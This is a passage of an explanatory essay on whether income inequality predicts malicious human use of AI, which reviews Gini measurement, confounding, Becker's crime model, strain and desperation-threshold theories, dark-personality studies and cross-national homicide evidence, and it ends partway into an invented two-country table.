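# Does economic inequality predict malicious use of powerful technology?

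## The claim and how it can be tested

Some AI researchers hold that more equal societies would face less misuse of AI. Misuse here means the deliberate use of a technology by individuals, groups or states to harm others. Economists and criminologists have studied for decades whether income inequality is associated with homicide, theft and political violence, and they have long national records of these harms. AI misuse is newer and there are few records of it, so much of the case for the claim is extrapolated from the older harms.

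Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, made the claim in early 2017. He said that in a society with "a lot of violence, a lot of inequality", the risk of people misusing AI or using it irresponsibly "is much greater". Conn (2017) reported the remark that March in *Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI. The article discussed one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which states that everyone should share in the prosperity AI creates. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW in Australia, told Conn that unshared prosperity was fracturing societies, but he thought most technologies had this problem.

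Bengio's sentence comes from a longer answer in *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), published that January. In that answer, he counted irresponsible and malicious uses of AI among the greatest dangers and added that a more egalitarian society worldwide could reduce them. He was therefore proposing a way to prevent misuse, not only saying where to expect it, though neither article offers data.

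Bengio returned to the idea in May 2023 in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He considers a person who deliberately builds an AI system to kill on a vast scale, and asks how societies could have fewer such people. His answer includes food and health care for everyone, better schooling, mental health care, an end to war, and a great reduction in wealth inequality to minimise strong feelings of injustice. This version includes a mechanism, in which inequality creates a sense of injustice, which leads to anger and sometimes violence. It also concerns wealth inequality, which measures of income do not capture. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, December 2025) lists "destructive chaos from weak actors" among three new kinds of catastrophic risk, though the remedy in its summary is to manage advanced AI as a global public good.

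### Prediction, cause and remedy

These statements combine three claims that require different evidence. The predictive claim is that unequal countries produce more misuse. A list of countries with their levels of inequality and misuse would be enough to test it, and a forecaster needs nothing more. The causal claim is that inequality causes misuse. The policy claim is that reducing inequality would reduce misuse.

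Inequality can predict misuse without causing it. If corruption both widens income gaps and shields criminals, unequal countries will produce more crime even if the gaps don't cause any of it. Inequality might also push people towards misuse in countries where few have the computers or training to act on it, in which case a comparison of countries would show no pattern despite the causal effect.

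Even if inequality causes malicious use of powerful technology, reducing inequality might not prevent it. Inequality may do lasting harm to children and institutions, which a change in the tax code would not repair for a generation. A government might also reduce inequality in ways that cause new conflict. And Bengio's 2023 proposals combine several policies, so if a country built schools and clinics, redistributed wealth and then saw less violence, the schools could be the reason rather than the redistribution.

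### Where misuse comes from, and how much of it there is

Bengio's 2017 statement places the risk inside the unequal society. This fits stabbings, where attacker and victim nearly always share a country, but not online fraud, where they may be in different countries. A test therefore has to distinguish the source country, where the offender works, from the target country, where the victims are.

Surveys of victims are easily misread as evidence about where offenders live. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) covers the taking, creating and sharing of intimate images without consent, and threats to share them. Almost a quarter of respondents across the surveyed countries reported at least one such experience. Rates were lowest in European countries, many of which also have fairly even incomes. This pattern describes where victims live, so it doesn't show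 that more equal countries have fewer offenders, even though it appears to. The most common experience was a threat to share images, which an offender can send from anywhere with an internet connection.

The amount of misuse can also mean either the number of offenders per person or the total number. Suppose one country has 10 million people and 50 offenders, while another has 300 million people and 600 offenders. The small country has the higher rate, 5 per million against 2, but the large one has twelve times as many offenders. A study of whether inequality changes behaviour needs the rate, while the total matters more for planning defences.

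Severity has to be measured separately from frequency, because a count of incidents alone would treat a clumsy scam and an attack on a hospital as equal. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that held 1,498 incidents in June 2026, 567 of them in the category of malicious actors. Each incident has severity scores from 0 to 5 for different kinds of harm and for direct, indirect and inferred effects. The rate of malicious use may hardly matter for the worst cases. Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that a few people with violent or misguided intentions are enough to cause major harm once they have access to a sufficiently dangerous technology.

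### The Gini coefficient

Income inequality is how unevenly income falls across the people of a country. Statisticians measure it before or after taxes and transfers, and the two figures can lie far apart in a country with a large welfare state. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has everything. Many publications multiply it by 100. For n people with incomes x₁ to xₙ and mean income μ, the formula is:

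G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

The top of the fraction adds up the income difference for every ordered pair of people, so each difference enters twice.

Take five people with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. Their mean income is 40. The poorest person differs from the other four by 10, 20, 30 and 90. The person with 20 differs from those above by 10, 20 and 80, the person with 30 by 10 and 70, and the person with 40 by 60. These ten differences add up to 400, or 800 over ordered pairs. The bottom of the fraction is 2 × 25 × 40 = 2,000, and 800 / 2,000 gives a Gini of 0.40. (If one of the five had all the income the result would be 0.80; the maximum approaches 1 only as the population grows.)

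The Gini leaves out several things relevant to misuse. Incomes of 5, 10, 45, 60 and 80 also give a Gini of exactly 0.40, but the richest person takes 40% of all income, compared with 50% in the first example, and the poorest person has half as much as in that example. The first society should be more dangerous if resentment of the very rich drives people to harm others, and the second should be more dangerous if destitution does. The Gini can't distinguish the two, so researchers interested in the very rich use top shares instead, such as the portion of income that goes to the top 1%. An income Gini also leaves out wealth, which can be very unequal even in a country where gaps in income are modest.

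The Gini also does not depend on who holds which income. Suppose the people with incomes of 10, 20 and 30 belong to one ethnic group or region and those with 40 and 100 belong to another. The group averages are 20 and 70, and political movements form around this sort of division. If the people with 10, 20 and 100 are instead in one group and those with 30 and 40 are in the other, the averages are about 43 and 35, but the Gini is still 0.40.

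National figures also omit the gap between countries. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates inequality within countries from inequality between them, and notes that the gap between countries has narrowed over the past 30 years. That gap could matter more than domestic inequality for crimes that cross borders. A fraudster in a poor country with fairly even incomes may compare their pay with what their victims abroad earn.

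### State capacity and the problem of cause

The main rival to inequality as an explanation is state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including collecting taxes, policing and enforcing law. Researchers have no agreed measure of it. Some use tax revenue as a share of national income, reasoning that a state able to collect taxes can probably do other difficult things. But a capable state may choose low taxes, and an oil producer with a weak administration can still have high revenue. Other researchers use ratings based on the views of experts, businesses and households, such as the World Bank's scores for government effectiveness and the rule of law, though raters may score countries highly just because they are prosperous.

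State capacity is also an example of a confounder, here a common cause of inequality and misuse. A government that cannot collect taxes cannot redistribute much income, and if it also cannot run a police force, offenders go free. Inequality and crime then rise together without one causing the other. A confounder can also hide a relation. *When Generative AI Meets Inequality and Kleptocracy*, a blog post from January 2026, cites a *World Development* study that found that low-income countries together supplied less than 1% of global ChatGPT traffic in early 2024. If poverty goes with wide income gaps and also keeps people from using AI, some unequal countries will show little AI misuse for reasons unrelated to how their citizens feel about inequality.

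A mediator is a step on the path by which inequality affects misuse. In a related example, PsyPost's *Moralization intensifies as economic inequality grows* reports that people in more unequal countries judged others' conduct more harshly, and that the belief that social norms were breaking down mediated part of this relation. A researcher should adjust for confounders, because they create a false link, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the real effect. The same factor can be both a confounder and a mediator. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* describes a possible loop in which rising inequality erodes democracy and a weakened democracy loses its power to restrain inequality. Holding democracy constant in a study of inequality and misuse might therefore make the estimate more accurate or less accurate.

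Two methods go some way towards isolating cause:

- A within-country comparison sets a country against itself over time; statisticians call the method fixed effects. The researcher subtracts each country's own average from its yearly figures, then asks whether years of unusually high inequality were also years of unusually high crime. Causes that never change, such as geography or colonial history, drop out. Causes that do change, such as the spread of the internet, remain. The method also works poorly when inequality barely moves, and in most countries the Gini moves slowly.
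- An instrumental variable is a factor that moves inequality but affects the outcome in no other way. The researcher uses it to predict inequality, then relates only the predicted part to crime. Soil suited to sugar cane might serve, since plantations concentrated land in few hands. The estimate fails if the plantation past also left weak courts, because weak courts could raise crime by themselves. No statistical test can fully rule out a second route of this kind, so readers have to judge the story behind the instrument.

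Causation may also run the other way, with AI increasing inequality. *Beyond Misuse*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that AI can create the conditions for political violence by displacing workers and concentrating wealth, whether or not the people who commit it use AI. The article does not test this theory.

### From motive to victim

For inequality to lead to misuse, someone has to want to do harm, know how, avoid the law and reach a victim. Inequality could affect each of these separately.

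Bengio had motive in mind. Researchers often describe motive in terms of relative deprivation, the sense of having less than others, or less than one is owed, whatever one's absolute income. Skill depends on schooling, equipment and practice, which poor people in unequal countries may lack. AI affects skill most directly. *Beyond Misuse* describes work on a "capability floor", the minimum technical competence an attacker needs, which AI may lower. Protection from the law depends on whether the police in the source country are able and willing to act. Reach across borders determines whether the harm stays in the society that produced the offender.

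The parts multiply, so the overall effect is hard to guess. Suppose inequality raises the share of people with a motive by half and cuts the share of those people who have the skill by a third. Then 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, and the number of people both willing and able doesn't change. A study of final outcomes would find no relation, even though inequality had increased motive, as Bengio feared. If a tool then supplied the missing skill, the effect would show up in outcomes.

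### Why the evidence comes from older harms

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether income inequality predicts AI misuse across countries. *AI literacy for safe deployment* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) comes closest. It examined how AI incidents and hazards in 62 countries between 2014 and 2024 related to national AI talent and to the institutions and rules around AI. Countries with more talent had more reported incidents, but this link was weaker where institutions were stronger. Park, Kim and Kim attribute the higher counts partly to "capture", meaning that countries with many AI specialists also notice and report more incidents.

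Incident databases would be a weak basis for the missing test. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* sorts incidents into six mechanisms, including misuse, AI failures, failures of human oversight and attacks on AI systems, and a raw national total mixes them all. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), which applies within-country models to AI incidents in ten rich democracies, warns that a year without recorded incidents is not evidence of safety, because the database it uses depends on public reporting. Reports of malicious actors using AI have also risen eightfold since 2022, according to TIME, and no country's Gini coefficient changes that fast. Inequality might help explain where misuse comes from, but not this growth, for which the most obvious explanation is the spread of the tools.

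*Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest digital evidence, a survey of 15,202 people in 30 countries that found more online hostility where incomes were less equal. The study's main limits, according to Dolan's (2026) news report *Social media users tend to face more political hostility*, are that the answers are self-reported and come from a single point in time, and that hostility could itself worsen inequality. People who were hostile online were also hostile face to face, which suggests that people have the same motives in both settings. But abuse on social media takes no special skill and seldom requires evading the police, so the finding addresses only some of the conditions for serious misuse.

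A study of political instability, described in Informed Comment (2025), suggests that technology can change the effect of inequality. The study compared Gini figures with the World Bank's political stability scores for more than 120 countries from 1996 to 2020. It concluded that inequality alone is rarely enough to drive instability, and that internet access turns grievance into political action. Unrest is different from malicious use of technology, and much of it is lawful protest. Still, if the result is right, an average taken over decades when few people were online could understate the current effect of inequality.

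That leaves older harms as proxies. Each resembles AI misuse in some respects and departs from it in others.

| Harm | What it shares with AI misuse | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | A motive to hurt someone | Needs little skill; killer and victim usually live in the same country |
| Theft | A motive of gain, as in AI-assisted fraud | Mostly local; records depend on victims going to the police |
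| Terrorism | Political grievance, sometimes acted on across borders | Rare in most countries, and often dependent on recruits, money and weapons |
| Cybercrime | Technical means, distant victims and offenders beyond the reach of the victims' police | Investigators often struggle to establish the source country |
| Mass-casualty attacks | The severity that worries AI researchers most | Too few cases for reliable national rates |

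Homicide has the best records but least resembles the malicious use of powerful technology. A firm link between inequality and murder would support the part of Bengio's argument about anger, but murderers do not usually need technical training or attack people on other continents. Cybercrime is a closer match, although AI now supplies some of the expertise that beginners used to need before they could take part. AI misuse also differs from other crimes because the company that runs a commercial model can sometimes see an attempt and close the account, without depending on any country's police.

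## Why inequality might lead more people to do harm

*Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (De Courson and Nettle, 2021) distinguishes compositional and psychosocial explanations of how a country's income distribution could affect people's behavior. In a compositional explanation, a wider spread of incomes around the same average leaves the people at the bottom poorer in absolute terms, which gives them a reason to commit crimes. For example, in a society of five people with a mean income of 40, nobody is destitute if incomes range from 30 to 50, but somebody has to live on 10 if they range from 10 to 100. In a psychosocial explanation, people notice the gaps around them and become more competitive, anxious or selfish, even if they are financially comfortable themselves.

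The remedy also depends on whether poverty or inequality itself causes the harm. A government could address poverty by raising the lowest incomes, whatever the rich earn, but that would not be enough if inequality is the cause.

### Crime as a calculation

The American economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that offenders weigh costs and benefits much as other people do when they choose a job. In simplified form, a person offends when:

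(1 − p) × g > p × f + w

Here g is the gain from the crime, p is the probability of punishment, f is the offender's loss if punished, and w is the lawful income the offender gives up. The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is the expected penalty plus the lost lawful income.

Suppose someone can earn 200 in a week of lawful work, or spend the week planning a burglary that would bring in 300 but carries a 10% risk of getting nothing and facing a penalty worth 1,000. The burglary's expected gain is 0.9 × 300 = 270, which is less than the expected penalty plus the lost wages, 100 + 200 = 300, so this person goes to work. Now suppose the income gap widens. The person's pay falls to 150, and the richest households own more, so the burglary would bring in 350. The expected gain rises to 315 while the expected penalty plus lost wages falls to 250, so the person chooses burglary without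 any change in morals.

Inequality could move the other two terms, the risk of punishment and the penalty, in either direction. Rich households in an unequal city may buy alarms and hire guards. If that raises the risk of punishment to 25%, the expected gain drops to about 263, the cost rises to 400, and the burglary no longer pays. The risk would fall in a city that cannot fund its police. A prison term costs low earners less in lost pay, while a fine that would ruin a poor offender hardly affects a rich one.

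Becker's model predicts more crime where lawful pay is low compared with what a person could take, and where punishment is unlikely. It therefore makes no firm prediction about how crime varies with the Gini coefficient. When a fraudster steals from foreigners, for example, the gain depends on incomes abroad, and domestic inequality matters mainly through its effect on the fraudster's own lawful pay.

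The part of the model about lawful pay is well supported. According to De Courson and Nettle, poor returns to lawful work help explain differences in offending both within and between societies. They also cite a study of US counties in which the prevalence of poverty fully accounted for the link between inequality and property crime, as a compositional explanation predicts.

The evidence is weaker for the part about penalties. If offenders calculate as Becker supposed, harsher sentences should reduce crime, but research has not clearly shown that they do. Offenders seem to respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity, and even that response may be modest. Becker's possible explanation was that people who like risk might offend even when crime leaves them worse off on average, because they are drawn to the chance of a large gain. But most people dislike risk, so this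 explanation requires a reason why offenders are different.

### Strain and relative deprivation

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1938 that American society taught everyone to want wealth but gave many people few lawful ways to get it. Some of those people still pursue wealth, but by unlawful means, a response Merton called "innovation". Criminologists call this account strain theory.

Strain theory assumes that rich and poor people want the same things. It predicts that poverty causes the most crime where people expect to rise and can't, so a poor country where people have modest ambitions could have less crime than a richer one where everyone is promised success. It also predicts that social mobility reduces crime, because people who can rise lawfully have less reason to break the law. Places in the United States with more mobility between generations do have lower crime rates,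 but De Courson and Nettle point out that the economists who found this pattern think crime holds back mobility. A direct test would compare people with equal incomes but different ambitions, and the theory would be wrong if the frustrated people committed no more crime than the contented ones.

In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr linked rebellion to relative deprivation, the gap between what people believe they are entitled to and what they believe they can get. In his account, discontent can grow while incomes rise if expectations rise faster. Later researchers extended the idea from individuals to groups. Obaidi and Kunst argue in *The Role of Relative Deprivation in the Process of Radicalization* (2025) that people often support violent extremism because they believe their group unfairly has less than others.

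A Gini coefficient measures actual income inequality, whereas this theory is about perceived inequality. Inequality makes people angry only if they notice the gap, compare themselves with those on the other side of it and judge it unfair. A country could have a high Gini coefficient without many people doing all three. Bengio's 2023 argument depends on the same steps.

Recent surveys support the link from injustice to violence better than the link from inequality to injustice. *Group-Based Injustice, but Not Group-Based Economic Inequality, Predicts Political Violence* (Sakstrup and Bartusevičius, 2024) found this in 18 African countries. Other survey research in Africa suggests that seeing themselves as poorer than others is unlikely to make people join in violence, but expecting their own position to get worse makes them more inclined to. That points to fear of loss, which a recession could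 cause in equal and unequal countries alike.

*An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared relative deprivation with other risk factors. The researchers surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries in early 2023 and asked how willing they were to use violence for their party or religion. An earlier meta-analysis had linked this willingness about equally to perceived discrimination (a correlation of 0.37) and to the feeling that one's group is deprived (0.36). When Bélanger and colleagues put the leading risk factors into the same models, perceived discrimination was still clearly associated with willingness to use violence. It was one of the three strongest factors, along with a readiness to find moral excuses for violence and an obsessive attachment to the cause. Relative deprivation was not among the three.

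The comparison put relative deprivation at a disadvantage. If feeling deprived leads people to excuse violence, those excuses are part of deprivation's effect, and the models understate how much deprivation matters. Respondents in most of the countries also supported a governing party, so they may have less reason than others to feel left out. The results for perceived discrimination have limits too. The association held between people in the same country, but the estimate for differences between countries was slightly negative and too imprecise to show a direction. Among 80 jihadist offenders in Spanish prisons, the association was weak enough to be consistent with no association.

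The causal order is uncertain too. *The unfairness we feel*, an experimental study of relative deprivation and aggression, suggests that angry people who feel deprived selectively notice evidence that they are right, which makes them angrier. If so, we can't tell from a survey that finds anger and a sense of deprivation in the same people which came first.

### The desperation threshold

Becker left open why offenders take gambles that lose on average. Benoît de Courson and Daniel Nettle draw an explanation from the biology of foraging. An animal that will starve tonight without a large meal should try a risky feeding place, because it would starve on a small, safe meal anyway. De Courson and Nettle suppose that people also face disaster if their resources fall below a certain level, which for a tenant might be the amount needed to pay the rent.

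Each agent in their model has a stock of resources and chooses one of three actions in every round:

- Foraging alone costs 1 unit and returns 1. It is safe but produces no surplus.
- Cooperating in a group of five also costs 1. It returns 1.2 if nobody in the group exploits the others, and nothing if somebody does.
- Exploiting means joining a cooperating group and trying to take what it produces. It brings in 5 units with a probability of two-thirds and a punishment of 10 units with a probability of one-third.

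Exploiting returns 2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 10 = 0 on average, so an agent interested only in average returns would never choose it over successful cooperation. But the agents try to maximise fitness, the biologist's measure of long-run success. Fitness rises with resources, and the model subtracts a fixed penalty in any round that leaves an agent's resources below zero, the desperation threshold.

Leaving aside the model's random shocks to resources, an agent with −2 units stays at −2 if it forages alone and rises to −1.8 if it cooperates successfully. Only exploiting can lift it above the threshold of zero in one round. Exploiting has a two in three chance of success, which would bring the agent to 3. If it fails, the agent falls to −12, but it would have stayed below zero without exploiting.

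If the punishment doubles to 20, exploiting loses more than 3 units on average, but it still gives the agent two chances in three of escape, while the other actions give none. More severe punishment therefore deters agents below the threshold very little. Raising the probability of punishment works slightly better because it reduces the chance of escape, which leads some agents close to the threshold to gamble on cooperation instead. The most desperate agents exploit even when they will almost certainly fail. An agent with 20 units has no such reason to exploit and does best by cooperating, if it can trust its partners.

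De Courson and Nettle then simulated populations of 500 agents that each chose the best action for their situation. They kept average starting resources at 5.5 and varied the spread. With a standard deviation of 3, nearly all agents ended up cooperating and growing richer. With a standard deviation of 4, cooperation vanished within a few rounds. If starting resources follow a bell curve, about 3% of agents in the more equal population start out desperate, with resources below zero, compared with about 8% in the less equal one, even though the average is the same.

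A small minority can do this much damage because, with the payoffs above, cooperating beats foraging alone only if the chance that the whole group is honest exceeds 1/1.2, or about 83%. If one agent in ten exploits, the chance that four random partners are all honest is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Agents with plenty of resources therefore forage alone, so nobody produces a surplus and desperate agents remain desperate. Very severe punishment can make matters worse in a population near the tipping point, because an agent punished once loses so much that it has to keep exploiting. Reducing inequality partway through a simulation moved a population out of this trap, but recovery took time.

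In rich countries, the effect of inequality depends heavily on where the threshold lies. If it is a fixed amount, such as the cost of enough food, a wealthy society could be very unequal without anyone falling below it. If it rises with average income, because a tolerable life costs more in a rich country, inequality keeps its effect however rich the country becomes. De Courson and Nettle consider the rising threshold reasonable but acknowledge that nobody has shown such thresholds to be widespread. Their model also leaves out family, reputation and friendship, and its populations end up at one of two extremes that no real country resembles.

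Some outside evidence is consistent with the model. The Eastern Cherokee, a Native American people with a high poverty rate, began to distribute casino income without conditions. Minor offending then fell among young people in the households that received it, even though the courts had not changed. The payments raised incomes at the bottom, so this is evidence about poverty and only indirectly about inequality.

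*Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023) tested the model with four online experiments on 1,000 British and American adults. De Courson and Nettle were on the team. Participants played in groups of eight for points worth small sums of money. In each round they could cooperate, work alone or steal, and stealing lost them points on average. Ending a round below a set number of points cost them 20 US cents or 50 British pence, depending on the experiment, so a few bad rounds could wipe out their earnings.

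People did steal more below the threshold. In the first experiment, the odds of stealing were 2.6 times as high below it as above it. Players could have been reacting to losing points or to other players' thefts, so the later experiments added games without a threshold. In the third, having fewer than 200 points roughly tripled the odds of stealing when 200 was a threshold and made no difference when it wasn't. This is good evidence that the threshold itself changes behaviour, at least in a game where the most a player could lose was a few pounds.

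The results gave less support to the theory's prediction that a harsher penalty would deter players facing a threshold less than players without one. Doubling the penalty for players who were caught seemed to reduce stealing, although the estimate was also consistent with no effect. Players facing a threshold did not respond less to the harsher penalty than the other players did.

The fourth experiment compared equal and unequal sets of players. In equal sets, everyone started with 205 points, just above the threshold. In unequal sets, players started with 180, 190, 220 or 230, so the average was the same but half of them started below the threshold. The planned analysis, which covered the whole game, found no clear difference in stealing. Radkani and colleagues then noticed that many of the poorer players had climbed back above the threshold by about the fourth round. In the first four rounds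 alone, the odds of stealing were nearly twice as high in the unequal sets, but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the data, and the estimate was just too uncertain to rule out no effect. Even in those rounds, trust was no lower in the unequal sets. The experiments therefore support the claim that desperate people steal more, but give much weaker support to the claim that inequality increases stealing across a whole society.

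*Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* presents a later model that extends the threshold to violence. The model assumes that using violence makes people look tough, so others are less likely to exploit them. Where many people are desperate enough to steal, even those with no wish to steal have a reason to look dangerous. The paper offers this as a possible explanation, sufficient to produce the observed pattern but not necessarily the true cause. The mechanism also requires others to know who committed the violence, so it fits street violence better than anonymous online attacks.

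### Trust and personality

In de Courson and Nettle's simulations, inequality lowers everyone's trust, including that of the rich. Surveys also find that inequality is linked to distrust, even after adjusting for people's own poverty. But the distrustful agents in the model keep to themselves rather than attack anyone. A theory that distrust leads to harm therefore needs another step, in which people who see others cheat come to think of cheating as normal, or become more callous as they grow up.

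Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025), in *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in "dark" personality across countries*, looked for that step in a very large dataset. They used a questionnaire on the Dark Factor of Personality, or D, the tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense and to hold beliefs that justify it. One item asks whether the respondent would take a punch so that somebody they disliked would receive two. D is meant to be what psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and similar traits have in common. Hilbig (2022) compared several hundred statistical models and found that D alone was enough to represent the social preferences in those traits.

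Zettler and colleagues studied 1,791,542 people in 183 countries and a separate sample of 144,576 people in the 50 US states. They gave each country and state a single score combining corruption, income inequality, poverty and homicide in 2000–2004, about 20 years before most people answered. People in places with worse scores had higher D on average, both across countries and across states.

*Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals* (Dolan, 2025) describes the effect sizes as small but statistically significant. *"Dark" personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality*, a statement from the lead author's university, the University of Copenhagen, calls them "moderate". With nearly two million respondents, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so significance is little evidence of how much the conditions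 matter. Ingo Zettler, the lead author, argues that small differences in such traits can still cause great harm to society. His argument depends on how a shift in the average affects the extremes.

The association doesn't estimate the effect of inequality alone, because the study combined the four conditions into one score. It used principal component analysis, which weights several measures so that the total captures as much of their shared variation as possible. A country with wide income gaps and few murders can therefore have the same score as one with narrow gaps and many murders. The conditions also play different causal roles. Corruption may be a confounder that widens income gaps and teaches people to cheat, while homicide may be a result of inequality or of the personalities the study sets out to explain. Zettler and colleagues found a similar pattern with an index of rule-breaking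 that covered tax evasion and fraudulent politics. Their finding makes the link with bad conditions in general more credible, but makes it harder to argue that inequality is the important condition.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, criticised the study that October in a blog post, *Aversive statistical methods explain differences in "dark" publication in PNAS*. He mainly objected that it reports correlations and then interprets them causally without any method for isolating cause. The 20-year gap makes it less likely that personality produced the conditions, but it does not rule out confounders, since countries with corrupt courts in 2002 often still had them in 2022. Gelman also noted that the correlations were weak and that the researchers adjusted for age and sex only in secondary checks. He doubted that callousness is a general trait, because people behave badly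 in some settings and well in others.

The sample is another weakness, as the researchers acknowledge. People found the questionnaire online and filled it in because they wanted feedback on their personality. In a poor country, those people may be unusually urban, rich or educated. The study also doesn't record how long participants had lived in their current location.

A commenter on Gelman's post pointed out that every country's average was below the midpoint of the answer scale, so anything that pulls answers towards the middle raises a country's D score. Careless answering would have this effect, as would a cultural habit of avoiding strong answers, which psychologists have reported in East Asia. The national results give some reason to take this seriously. According to BBC Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science*, China, Japan and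 South Korea had high D scores although many Asian countries had only middling social conditions. Singapore scored high despite good conditions, and Zambia scored very low despite bad ones. The same association appeared among US states, where translation is largely not a problem, but Louisiana and Mississippi had much lower D scores than their conditions would suggest.

Zettler has not answered these criticisms point by point, but he accepts part of the main one. He told BBC Science Focus that the study was correlational, so it could not show what happens when conditions change. He still expects people to behave less selfishly in more stable and equal surroundings.

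Other personality studies do not settle the question. The psychologist Peter Jonason and colleagues compared 49 countries and found that narcissism was associated with corruption and gender inequality, while psychopathy and Machiavellianism were unrelated to measures of a society's health. *Scientists identify ecological factors that predict dark personality traits across 48 countries* (Dolan, 2025) reports links between such traits and natural disasters and skewed sex ratios during childhood, which taxation can do little to change. Evidence from behaviour is more persuasive than questionnaires. Jonathan Schulz, a behavioural economist at George Mason University, and his colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, without watching the dice, and estimated from the odds how many were lying. Dishonesty was more common in countries with more corruption and rule-breaking.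 This supports the idea that people adapt to the conduct around them, but the link is with rule-breaking rather than income inequality.

### Profit, politics and skill

Becker's model and the desperation threshold both explain crime for gain, and they fit theft and simple fraud best. Becker's model predicts crime by anyone whose lawful pay is too low compared with what they could gain from crime, while the desperation threshold predicts it by people in acute need. Neither explains why someone would plant a bomb for a cause that will never pay them. De Courson and Nettle note that violence without material gain seems to depend less on individual poverty than property crime does, though it is related to inequality.

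Relative deprivation fits political violence better, especially when people believe that another group is mistreating theirs, but it may account for only some cases. *The psychology of offensive and defensive intergroup violence*, a study of 18,128 people in 58 countries, distinguishes the intention to use violence to defend one's group from the intention to attack another. Grievance is an obvious motive for defence, but people who want their group to dominate others may have no grievance, and a fairer distribution of income would give them no reason to stop.

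Harm for its own sake fits neither pattern. The person in Bengio's example, who builds an AI system to kill on a vast scale, might have a political motive or might simply want people to suffer. Only the personality mechanism covers the second motive, and it has the weakest causal evidence of the four mechanisms.

Becker's model can be applied to skilled offenders, though none of these theories was designed for them. Skill raises both the gain from crime and lawful pay. A programmer who could steal 5,000 a month has little reason to do it if an honest job pays 6,000, but a strong reason if the only honest job pays 500. The temptation therefore depends on how much skilled people can earn lawfully, and a Gini coefficient can be a misleading guide to that. In some countries, incomes are unequal partly because employers pay programmers and scientists far more than other workers. There, higher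 inequality would go with less temptation for the people most able to misuse technology.

The desperation threshold explains less about people with scarce skills, who seldom face destitution. But De Courson and Nettle also examined cases where punishment is so unlikely or so mild that exploiting brings a net gain on average. Two groups of agents then exploit, the desperate and the comfortable. If the risk of punishment falls to one in ten, exploiting returns 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 units a round, far more than cooperation. An agent with 30 units can lose 10 and stay above the threshold. An agent with 6 units would fall below it if punished, so it doesn't exploit. A wider spread of resources would add to both groups, but the comfortable agents exploit only because punishment is unlikely or mild.

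Strain theory suggests a different kind of skilled offender, the graduate who can't find work in the profession they trained for. An unemployed engineer may face a wider gap between expectations and reality than a labourer who never expected much. The theory would therefore predict more such offenders in countries that educate more people than they can employ, which are not necessarily the most unequal countries. The Dark Factor measures willingness to harm others, not the ability to do so, so even complete data on Dark Factor scores would not show where the capable offenders are.

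## Inequality, homicide and theft

Homicide rates offer the best available test of whether inequality makes people more willing to hurt each other. Countries define homicide in similar ways, and police investigate it more thoroughly than any other crime. National rates also vary widely, from 0.25 per 100,000 people a year in Singapore to roughly 100 in El Salvador, with a world average of about 6, according to Oberwittler's *Lethal Violence* (2019), a review of research on national homicide rates.

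Even homicide records have large gaps. Only about a third of countries have official homicide statistics, and the World Health Organization estimates the rates for most of the others from social indicators such as infant mortality. A correlation between the estimated rates and infant mortality may therefore only reflect how the estimates were made. Some governments may also be hiding homicides. During the 2000s, the Russian police's homicide count fell from 34,000 to 18,000, while the count of unidentified bodies rose from 37,000 to 78,000.

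### Comparisons between countries

More unequal countries tend to have more homicides. Elgar and Aitken found a correlation of 0.80 between income inequality and homicide across 33 countries, so differences in inequality could account for almost two-thirds (0.80² = 0.64) of the differences in homicide in that sample. Countries with more inequality also tended to have less trust (a correlation of −0.64), which accounted for part of the link between inequality and homicide. But Oberwittler points out that the study could not establish whether distrust leads to violence or the other way around.

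The same pattern appears in larger reviews. In *Poverty, Income Inequality, and Violent Crime*, Hsieh and Pugh (1993) pooled 76 correlations from 34 studies and concluded that poverty and income inequality are each associated with more violent crime. The correlations were not adjusted for other factors. In Amy Nivette's 2011 meta-analysis of cross-national studies, inequality was among the strongest predictors of homicide. However, most research in this field has compared countries at a single point in time. Averaging many such studies makes the result more precise, but it can't remove a confounder that affects all of them.

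Schargrodsky and Freira (2023), in *Inequality and Crime in Latin America and the Caribbean*, estimated the relation between inequality and homicide from 1,333 yearly observations covering 125 countries between 1995 and 2017. After adjusting for economic growth, primary schooling and extreme poverty, they found that a Gini coefficient 10 points higher on the 100-point scale was associated with 8.4 more homicides per 100,000 people.

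Much of that figure comes from Latin America, which has both very unequal incomes and very high homicide rates. When Schargrodsky and Freira gave each continent its own baseline, the estimate fell by half, to 4.3 homicides, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 9. Latin American and Caribbean countries had about 13 more homicides per 100,000 than Western European countries with the same inequality, growth, schooling and poverty. The region's average was 21, so these factors left more than half of its homicides unexplained. Organised crime, small police forces and low rates of imprisonment are possible reasons. A Gini coefficient doesn't measure any of these, although all of them could be more common in places with a long history of inequality.

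### Countries compared with themselves

A strong relation between countries says little about what happens when one country becomes more or less equal. Consider two invented countries, each observed in two years:

| Country | Gini, first year | Gini, second year | Homicides per 100,000, first year | Homicides per 100,000, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 20 | 21 |

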